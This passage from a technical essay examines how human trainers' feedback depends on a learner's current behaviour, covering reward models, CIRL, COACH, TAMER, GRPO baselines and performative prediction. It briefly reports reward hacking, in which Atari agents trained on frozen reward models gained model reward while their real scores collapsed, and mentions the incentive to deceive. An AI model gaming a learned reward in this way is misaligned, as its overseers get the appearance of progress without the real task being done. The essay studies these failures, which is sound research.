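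Whether the trainer is part of the learning system still depends on the period we look at. Retzlaff and colleagues describe their phases as a cycle, in which a poor evaluation can send the team back to redesign the agent. For example, a team might train a model on 10,000 maths problems, find it weak at fractions, add 500 fraction problems and train it again. The labels are fixed within each run, but the second run's dataset depends on what the first policy did, so across both runs the team is a dynamical part of a slower system.

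### A reward model can stand in for the trainer

Premise 2 looks weak once developers put a reward model between the trainer and the policy, as Leike and colleagues recommend. The reward model learns *what* to achieve from the user's feedback, and the policy learns *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning. If the result is bad, developers can ask whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. They can also plug in a more capable agent without collecting the feedback again. Once they freeze the reward model, they can update the policy without further feedback from a person.

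For some policy-dependent labels, a frozen reward model trains the policy as well as the live trainer would, apart from noise. Suppose a single-step task has three actions worth 6, 7 and 8, and the trainer gives exact advantages. A reward model that learns the labels while the policy nearly always takes the action worth 6 will learn 0, +1 and +2. Once the policy nearly always takes the action worth 8, the trainer would give −2, −1 and 0. Every frozen label is now too high by 2. This offset is the only part of the labels that depends on the policy, and because it is the same for every action, it changes only the baseline and has no effect on the average step.

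This stops working if the trainer gives only praise (+1), blame (−1) or nothing (0). The frozen model then learns 0, +1 and +1, so it gives the action worth 7 the same value as the one worth 8. A live trainer would stop praising the action worth 7 once the policy had adopted it, but would keep praising the one worth 8.

Tasks with several steps cause a different problem, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does next. Suppose a bold opening move is worth 10 to a player who knows how to follow it up and 2 to one who doesn't, while a safe move is worth 5 to both. A reward model that learned its advantages from the weaker player's games will always rank the safe move higher. Here premise 2 is true of the trainer's labels, and freezing the labels changes what the policy learns.

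Developers can often avoid this by asking people to judge results and leaving software to work out the advantages. Who won a game, for example, doesn't depend on how the player usually plays. The trainer is then no longer a computational part of the system, though something else in the system still has to do that job. But people may not answer the question the developers asked. Leike and colleagues note that people who are supposed to give plain rewards often give ones that depend on the agent's policy.

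They also don't recommend leaving the reward model frozen. In their basic setup, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, so the user is outside the agent but "in the loop". They reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which new agents trained on frozen reward models earned increasing reward from the model while their actual game scores collapsed. This is a good reason to keep the trainer involved, but it doesn't support premise 2, because the computer could still calculate each update even though it was learning the wrong thing.

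The separation between trainer and learner becomes less clear in their plan for tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone. An agent from an earlier round helps the user evaluate the next agent, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel. The trainer is then a person together with a previously trained agent, and the person's share of the work shrinks from round to round.

### The trainer as a player in a game

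Unlike a critic, a trainer has purposes, so "part" may be the wrong word. A trainer who wants the learner to succeed will choose feedback for its effect. In game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, someone in this position is called a player.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour, usually assuming that they pursue it efficiently. The cooperative version (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of the starting state and of a parameter w, which sets the human's goal. Only the human sees w, though both know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the current state, choose an action and observe the other's action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ;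 w), where s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. Because this reward depends on a goal that only the human knows, both benefit when the human teaches the robot that goal and the robot learns it.

In the paper's example, a human makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth w and a staple 1 − w. If w = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that w is between 0 and 0.5, estimates it as the midpoint, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their reward is only 1.00, but the robot infers that w is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92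 to 51.

This sacrifice is worthwhile when w is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − w), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever w is, so making one of each is better when w is above 41/92. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips when w is below 51/92. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if w were exactly 0.5, so the best demonstration for this learner is different from the best way to do the task.

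Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot watches a program, playing the human, give a demonstration on a grid and later has to move around the grid alone. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An "instructive" one also visited other rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly drawn goals, robots that saw instructive demonstrations lost less reward through misjudging the goal. They lost least when they expected the human to act sensibly but imperfectly. The experiment shows how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but not that people teach this way.

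An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the human's incentive to teach. Their objection counts against placing the trainer in the environment, but it leaves open whether a player can be part of a learning system. Their game has an optimal pair of policies that depends on nothing from the past except the robot's current belief about the goal, w. The human's best action can thus depend on the learner's current state, much as a coach's remark depends on the runner's form, even though w never changes.

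They also prove that the game between the two players reduces to a decision problem with a single actor, a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The human's rule gives an action for each possible goal w. With 100 states of the world and 10 possible goals, the coordinator's problem has 1,000 hidden states, far fewer than the general theory of such games would suggest. They caution that this assumes someone can program both actors to follow an agreed plan. That isn't feasible with real people, although the solution might help to train them as teachers.

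The two descriptions are compatible but useful for different purposes. L(x, y, π) is enough to work out the next update, whatever the trainer's motives. But if a developer changes how the learner interprets feedback, a person who notices the change may start giving different feedback, while a critic keeps computing the same quantity. The person's labelling rule then depends on the learner's design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt in this way, choosing demonstrations that teach quickly even if the algorithm assumes they are simply doing the task well.

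Researchers often use CIRL to model how a robot comes to share a person's goals, according to Li, Shi and colleagues in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies this approach, which it calls assistance games, to a Minecraft assistant that helps a user build a house without knowing the design. It contrasts this with RLHF, where the user's chat messages are just part of the environment state that the policy responds to. *AssistanceZero* also claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the user's true goal instead of on feedback. This follows from how the game defines success, but a developer who can only estimate the goal from what people say and do still has to worry about misleading evidence.

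The game also assumes that the human knows w from the start. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a student thesis, argues that people don't necessarily know their own reward function ahead of time. Someone may have to read several summaries before they know what they want from one. If the policy's outputs help form the goal, w is no longer fixed, and the trainer is a dynamical part of the system as well as a player in the game.

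The assumption of a shared reward is also doubtful for hired raters. Economists study such relationships as *principal-agent* problems, in which an employer has to design incentives for someone with interests of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish these models from CIRL because a robot has only the wishes its designers give it. Raters, however, have their own interests. One paid a fixed sum per comparison gains by working fast, and may be more tempted to guess when the policy's two answers are both good and hard to tell apart. Such a rater's labels would become noisier as the policy improved, even if their opinion of what makes a good answer never changed.

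## Trainers who judge against the learner's current behaviour

The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is the best-known evidence on whether people who train a machine judge it against its current behaviour, as a coach does with a runner.

### The virtual dog

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant had to train a dog on a grid of tiles to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told participants that the dog had already had some training and was now "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them by a detour that began with a step to the left, and a good dog took the shortest route around them.

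After every step, the participant moved a slider whose marks ran from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

Each dog made three walks, which the researchers had programmed in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. Some participants saw a bad dog on the first two walks, others an alright dog and others a good one. On the third walk, every dog was alright. Its first step was therefore the same for everyone, and a trainer with a fixed rule would have given it the same label whatever the dog had done before. The participants gave it these labels:

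| Dog's first two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people praised the step when the dog had behaved badly before and punished it otherwise. If earlier behaviour made no difference, gaps as large as those between the first group and each of the others would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The conference version of MacGlashan and colleagues' paper has the same figures but calls the three conditions improving, steady and degrading.

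Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could mean they expect more or get tired. Tiredness can't explain the results of the dog experiment, because every participant had watched two walks before the test step, and the feedback changed sign.

### How far one small task carries

The figures only partly fit the advantage function. An advantage compares a step with what the learner usually does, so a dog that had been alright all along should have scored about zero, and a formerly good dog should have scored lowest. Instead, the dog that had been alright all along had the lowest mean. The gap between it and the formerly good dog could easily be chance, but its mean of −18.3 probably isn't. Perhaps participants disliked the detour itself and gave extra credit to a dog that had stopped walking through the green tiles. Their labels would then have a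 fixed part as well as a part that depends on the learner.

People also disagreed a lot. At least half of those whose dog had previously behaved badly gave 24 or more, but the mean was only 9.8, so some of the others must have punished the step. Neither version of the paper gives the number of participants in its text.

Participants could easily compare each step with the dog's usual behaviour because they knew how skilled the dog was and judged one visible step at a time. A rater who reads two long summaries from an unfamiliar model has much less information for guessing what it usually writes. All the dogs followed the same program on the third walk, so the difference in labels came from what participants remembered.

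Feedback doesn't always taper off as a learner improves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. The researchers expected the messages to become less frequent, but the number per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. Participants said they sent more once they realised that the messages were helping. This doesn't contradict the dog experiment, because it concerns how often people give feedback. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, by Peng, Loftin and colleagues, mentions a study by Knox and colleagues in which trainers gave much the same feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or was giving a fixed performance. People may therefore compare a dog's behaviour with its past behaviour without meaning to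 teach it anything.

More recently, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for shifting standards in recordings of 50 people who had rated agents in three computer games, for five or ten minutes per game. They suspected that people first praise an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. They used an image model to map clips of behaviour, with similar clips close together, and coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, though less obviously in the bowling game. But the map doesn't show when people gave each rating, so careless raters would produce the same picture.

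*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar worry about language models, that working conditions change a rater's state during a session and distort the labels. It proposes a framework for auditing these changes.

### The middle action

The advantage of an action is its value Q minus V, and V is the average value of all the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one:

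Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

Suppose that three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, and that each of them ends the task, so nothing the learner does later can change these values. A trainer who gives exact advantages then responds as follows:

| What the learner does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each action a third of the time | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
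| Nearly always the best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with values of 6, 7 and 8, the middle action's label falls from +1 to −1. Praise for the best action falls from +2 to 0 as the learner adopts it, so a learner that has mastered the task no longer receives any praise.

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, animal trainers learn to give feedback this way. They praise a large improvement more than a small one, gradually stop praising an action once it is a habit, and reward a partly correct action until the animal can do better. Phasing out praise saves the trainer work and lets a satisfied trainer stop without having to announce that training is over.

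### How COACH works

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic program, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V for each situation. After every action, the critic computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic's estimate of the total reward was 5, the action's reward was 0, and the critic's estimate for the new situation is 6. With γ = 1, δ is +1, so the action turned out better than estimated. If the critic's estimates are right, δ equals the action's advantage on average.

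Since a trainer who gives advantages can supply this number, COACH needs neither a critic nor a reward from the environment. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the robot carries it out.
2. The trainer watches and gives feedback f, such as +1 or −1. Silence counts as 0.
3. COACH matches the feedback with an action from a moment earlier, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.
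4. The parameters change by Δθ = α f ∇θ log πθ(a | s), which is the policy-gradient update with the person's feedback in place of r − b.

A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds moves too fast for anyone to judge each action. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the gradients for recent actions, in which each action's weight shrinks by a factor λ per step. It multiplies this total, instead of a single gradient, by the trainer's feedback. In the robot tests, COACH used λ = 0.95 for feedback of +1 or −1, so an action from one second earlier kept about a fifth of its weight. For feedback of +4 it used λ = 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier kept 83 per cent. The trainer could thus reinforce either a single movement or a whole routine.

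In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. Their agent learned tasks in Minecraft from the screen image alone, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. To get more out of each judgement, the agent stores stretches of behaviour with their feedback and trains on them again later. It adjusts for changes in how likely the policy is to take the stored actions, but leaves the feedback unchanged. A +1 that the trainer gave a beginner for the middle action can therefore keep strengthening that action after the trainer would have switched to −1.

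### Why the trainer's standard can cancel out

The convergence argument for COACH covers any feedback whose average is Qπ(s, a) minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. That amount acts as a baseline, so the trainer could give the plain values 0, 1 and 2 without changing the average step.

A small example shows the cancellation at work. Give the policy one adjustable preference per action, and let the probability of each action be proportional to the exponential of its preference. Feedback f for an action then raises that action's preference by αf times the probability of doing something else. It lowers each other action's preference by αf times that other action's probability. Averaged over everything the policy might do, the change in the preference for action k is

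α π(k) ( f(k) − f̄ )

where f̄ is the average feedback that the policy gets. Suppose the policy takes the worst, middle and best actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three trainers with different standards then produce the same average step:

| Feedback for worst, middle, best | f̄ | Average change in the three preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.7 | −0.35α, +0.09α, +0.26α |
| −0.7, +0.3, +1.3 (advantages) | 0 | −0.35α, +0.09α, +0.26α |
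| −50, −49, −48 | −49.3 | −0.35α, +0.09α, +0.26α |

The update compares the actions, because making one more likely makes the others less likely. The trainer in the last row discourages whatever the learner tries, so the learner needs a great many attempts before the small differences between −50, −49 and −48 can be distinguished from noise. Using advantages reduces that noise.

According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a baseline may even be random, as long as it is independent of the output given the prompt. A trainer who takes a point off only when the learner picks the best action breaks this condition. The feedback for the worst, middle and best actions becomes 0, 1 and 1, so the learner no longer has a reason to prefer the best action to the middle one.

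The cancellation also assumes that the policy draws its actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires this, but they had their agent always take the most probable action, as in the original COACH, because people found a random mixture of actions hard to judge. A trainer who is too harsh about everything can make such a learner abandon its best action, because it never takes the other actions and so they never receive the same harsh feedback.

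### TAMER and out-of-date praise

TAMER, by contrast, treats the trainer's rule for giving feedback as fixed. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent keeps a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation. The agent moves its prediction towards each new judgement and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences.

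Agents can learn very quickly this way. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage, although some self-taught programs reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

Advantage feedback causes problems in TAMER because TAMER stores it. Suppose a learner keeps only the latest label for each of the three actions. The middle action earned +1 early on, and the learner hasn't tried it since. The learner now takes the best action habitually, so that action's latest label is 0. The stored labels therefore rank the middle action above the best one, 1 to 0, although their true values are 1 and 2.

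Knox and Stone's algorithm makes no update when the feedback is 0, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention, so a 0 can't lower the prediction for a good action. But faint praise still can. Suppose the predictions are +2 for the best action and +1 for the middle one, and each update moves a prediction halfway to the new label. Two labels of +0.5 lower the best action's prediction to 1.25 and then to 0.875, and the learner switches to the middle action. A trainer who is still watching will respond with −1, which lowers the middle action's prediction to 0, and the learner will switch back. If the trainer has left, the learner will keep choosing the middle action.

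MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove off. One reward was much less than the model had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below that for driving. With COACH, by contrast, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

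The researchers designed this scenario to expose the flaw. In their other robot tests, one of them acted as the trainer and deliberately used fading praise. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

Their simulation on a grid was a more even comparison. They tried three kinds of feedback with each of COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action, and ran every combination 99 times.

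| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for bad tiles | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Praise for every correct action | Fails, because it puts off finishing to collect more praise | Learns best | Learns nearly as well |
| Advantages | Mostly flounders, and 14% of runs still do badly after 100 episodes | Starts very badly, and 29% of runs never improve | Learns best |

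Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers assumed. A developer who doesn't know how a trainer will behave has some reason to prefer COACH, since it was never far behind once it had an eligibility trace.

None of these algorithms learns much from silence. Peng and colleagues point out that silence can mean "try something else" or "carry on", depending on the trainer. If a trainer says nothing after 10 per cent of correct actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones, silence is nine times as likely after a wrong action, so the learner should treat it as mild criticism. If the trainer has the opposite habits, the learner should treat silence as mild praise. Fading praise complicates this further, because a trainer can become more likely to stay silent after the same correct action as the learner improves.

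### A correction to COACH

The word "convergent" in COACH's name needs qualifying because the algorithm ignores the discount factor, γ, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. In their example, a learner starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going left earns 4 and then 10, whereas going right earns 10 immediately. The left route is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 9, less than the 10 for going right, but COACH counts it as 14 and goes left.

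COACH still converges in such cases, but to the wrong policy. Shah and colleagues find this problem with *reward feedback*, where the trainer gives the immediate reward for each action, and with *policy feedback*, where the trainer gives 1 for the action they have in mind and 0 for any other. The paper is inconsistent about advantages. Its abstract lists them among the kinds of feedback with which COACH can do badly, but in their analysis of that case Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH should converge.

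Their own version, E-COACH (for "episodic"), counts the steps t since the start of an episode and multiplies the feedback by γᵗ. It also lets every earlier action keep its full share of the eligibility trace e:

e ← e + ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

With reward feedback, the trace passes each reward back to all earlier actions, so every action gets credit for the discounted total that followed. With advantage feedback, passing the feedback back adds noise but no error on average. Each advantage already includes what comes later, but the future isn't counted twice on average, because the advantages of the learner's later actions average zero under its own policy, whatever it did earlier. With policy feedback, the learner can get the maximum of 1 at every step only by doing what the trainer has in mind, so the policy with the highest total is the trainer's target.

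Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, but the proof relies on assumptions that human trainers are unlikely to meet exactly. The trainer has to follow the relevant formula consistently, which for advantages means knowing the current policy. Participants who gave an average of −18.3 to a dog that hadn't changed were not following the formula consistently. E-COACH may also converge only to a local optimum, where no small change helps, or to a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads upwards.

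For policy feedback, the trainer must have one fixed target action in each situation. The proof also assumes that E-COACH learns a policy close to the best one for that feedback. If these two policies differ by at most δ in the paper's measure, the loss on the real task is at most Wδ, where W is the larger of the absolute values of the best and worst possible total rewards. For example, if W = 20 and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 1.

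Shah and colleagues' grid experiment, with ten runs per combination, agreed with the proofs. But Q-learning also did well with advantage feedback, though it had mostly done poorly in the earlier simulation. The researchers have no proof for this combination, in which the policy and the feedback change each other and would have to settle together.

### When the algorithm sets the standard

Developers of language models can get relative feedback without asking a trainer for it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average score of a group of G responses to the same prompt:

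Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Suppose a response scores 7 and the other three in its group score 6. The average is 6.25, so the response has an advantage of +0.75. Later in training, when the other three score 8, the same response has an advantage of −0.75. This is the same reversal as with the middle action, although the trainer gave the response 7 points both times.

The group average includes the response's own score, so it isn't independent of the output. *Le Critique* (2026) calls the resulting estimate technically biased but not a serious problem. The algebra in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) explains why, because leaving out a response's own score would just multiply its advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. In the first example, the other three scores average 6, so the response would get +1 instead of +0.75. Including the response's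 own score reduces every advantage in a group of four by a quarter, and a higher learning rate makes up the difference.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This biases the estimate, as *ViRA* (2026) notes, because the divisor depends on the response too and varies from group to group. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the division multiplies every advantage by 2 when half the group is right, and by 4.1 when only one answer in a group of 16 is right. Training therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

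*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that the advantages of individual responses are biased even without this division, because a small group gives only a rough estimate of the policy's success rate. If a policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, the closest success rates a group of four can give are 0 and 25 per cent. This bias in individual advantages doesn't overturn the result about the average step over all groups.

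*CoRPO* (2025) raises another objection, that GRPO rewards a wrong response for being better than the others in its group. If a grader gives partial credit, a wrong answer with 0.3 points becomes more likely when the others have 0.1. Yet MacGlashan and colleagues recommend a similar reward, praise for the middle action, because it gives the learner a direction to move in. The outcome depends on whether the policy ever writes a better answer. If it sometimes does, that answer is reinforced more strongly, and the wrong answer's advantage eventually turns negative. If it never does, the whole group ends up with 0.3 points and learning stops.

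A human trainer can also judge the parts of a performance separately. Someone using COACH can praise one turn and punish the next, whereas GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage.

The group average partly protects against a rater whose standard shifts. If the rater becomes stricter and takes 2 points off every response in a group, the average also falls by 2 and the advantages stay the same. The average doesn't help if the standard changes halfway through a group, or if developers fit one reward model to scores from several months. Ji and Chen address the problem with such stored scores by turning them into comparisons between clips only a few seconds apart.

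### Rubrics that keep pace with the policy

Some recent systems also adjust the trainer's standard during training, even though the algorithm already subtracts a baseline. They do this because a rubric criterion stops being useful when every response in a group meets it. The criterion then adds the same number of points to each score, and subtracting the group average cancels those points, so the policy learns nothing from them.

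*RARE* (2026) replaces such a criterion with a check for differences in quality that remain, while keeping the number of criteria and the maximum score the same. For example, a response that meets three of four one-point criteria scores 0.75. If the system replaces one of those three with a check that the response fails, the score falls to 0.5. *DR Tulu* (2025) writes new criteria by comparing the current policy's responses with one another. It drops any criterion on which they all score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. During its training, new criteria penalised irrelevant computer code, and responses containing code became less common.

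These revisions can change how responses rank. A response that beats another on the old criteria may lose to it on the new ones, and subtracting an average baseline can't undo that. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that established theory guarantees that extra rewards are safe when they follow a particular kind of fixed formula. How fast a reward can change before it destabilises the learner remains an open question.

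An evaluator's standard can change even when nobody edits the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that an evaluator that keeps training on new outputs may come to apply a criterion such as "mathematical accuracy" differently. It proposes measuring this drift as 1 minus the correlation between the evaluator's current and original scores. An evaluator that now takes 2 points off every score would have zero drift, because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. The measure therefore excludes constant shifts, which a baseline would cancel, but detects changes in how outputs compare with one another. The survey describes its empirical validation as still open.

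## When learning settles if the labels move with the model

If labels depend on the model, each retraining makes the labels it used out of date. A team can collect new labels and retrain again, but it needs to know whether this ever ends and whether the final model is any good. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which retraining settles on a model close to the best available.

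Some predictions influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same mathematics applies to a policy trained on labels that depend on its current behaviour.

### Two meanings of "best model"

Let θ be a model's parameters. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. If the labels are fixed, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and the best model is the one with the lowest average loss.

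When D(θ) varies, there are two candidates for the best model. A *stable point* θₛ has the lowest loss of all models on the data that θₛ causes. A *performative optimum* θₒ has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it causes itself:

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₛ)

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

Here E is the average, and "argmin" is the value of θ that makes that average smallest. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a team can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data. To check whether it is optimal, the team would have to compare it with every other model, each on its own data.

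The map D has no memory, so it can describe a trainer who judges relative to the policy's current behaviour, but not one whose taste changes with what they have read.

### A coin that follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two points with a biased coin, and Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell the example as a story about loans. An applicant has a good record (x = +1) or a poor one (x = −1). The model's forecast that the applicant will repay is 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

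1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

The number μ is the effect of the record itself, and ε is the effect of the forecast. The outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the bank starts with θ = 0, it forecasts a 50 per cent chance of repayment for everyone, and 60 per cent of applicants with good records repay. The best fit to these data is θ = 0.1. But once the bank uses that model, 63 per cent of applicants with good records repay, so the next fit is θ = 0.13. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, which gives the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.13, 0.139, approaching μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. At that value, the forecast for applicants with good records matches their repayment rate of 64.3 per cent.

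### Why retraining settles

In this example, each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to 30 per cent of its previous value, from 0.143 to 0.043, then 0.013, then 0.004. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives general conditions for such shrinking in terms of three constants.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart in *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, so that moving the data point or the parameters by d changes the slope by at most βd. (This β is different from the one used for the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.) The *strong convexity* constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves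 upwards, so that at a distance d from the minimum, the slope is at least γd.

Write G(θ) for the model that results from retraining on the data that θ causes. The theorem states that for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

The proof compares retraining from two models that are a distance d apart:

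1. Their data distributions are at most εd apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At any given parameters, the average slope of the loss therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. At G(θ′), the slope on the data from θ′ is zero, because G(θ′) is the minimum there. On the data from θ, the slope at G(θ′) is then at most βεd. (This assumes that the minimum is not at the edge of the allowed range, a case that the full proof also covers.)
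4. Strong convexity makes that slope at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to G(θ), so this distance is at most εβd/γ.

A rule that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly from any starting point converges to it, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. In the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.3.

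Developers of large models usually take small gradient steps instead of fully retraining the model each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this also converges, but under a stricter limit on ε. When γ = β, the limit is close to 1/2 for tiny steps and lower for bigger ones, compared with 1 for full retraining.

### Where the guarantee fails

Retraining can cycle forever if any of the conditions fails. In one of the paper's counterexamples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is a small multiple of θ, such as 0.01θ. If θ is positive, y is positive too, so retraining gives θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The outcome depends only weakly on θ, but the loss has no curvature, so a small change in y can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other. Adding a penalty of (c/2)θ²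 gives the loss curvature, and for any c above 0.01 the model then converges to the stable point at 0.

Another counterexample has a well-behaved loss, (y − θ)², but data that change abruptly with θ. The outcome y is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The best fit is therefore θ = 1 when the current θ is below 1/2, and θ = 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and no stable point exists.

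Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem gives no guarantee for language models. Distances between parameters are also a poor measure of how differently two networks behave, since networks with different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

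Training on data from earlier rounds can help when the data shift too far in response to the model. Suppose that applicants in the loan example act against the forecast, with ε = −1.2, and that θ can be negative. Retraining from 0 then gives 0.1, −0.02, 0.124, −0.049 and 0.159, swinging more and more widely around the stable point at 0.045. If the bank instead trains on the last two rounds together, it gets 0.1, 0.04, 0.016, 0.066 and 0.051, and the swings die down. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that methods of this kind converge for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining. The old labels here are out of date, unlike those DAgger keeps, but they help by slowing the model's movement.

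### Sudden and strong reactions

In practice, small changes in a model often cause jumps in the data. If doctors treat every patient whose forecast risk is above a threshold, a tiny change in the forecast can change a patient's treatment and outcome. A trainer who stops praising a dog once it succeeds nine times out of ten would cause a similar jump in the labels.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) handles such jumps by letting the team pick a model at random for each prediction. A *stable mixture* is a set of models, with a probability for each, whose average loss is no higher than any single model's loss on the data that the mixture causes. In the second counterexample above, a team could toss a coin between θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.50. The outcome is then 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The mixture's average loss is 0.255,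 and the best single model for those data, θ = 0.5, has a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.005 of stability. Models closer together would reduce the gap.

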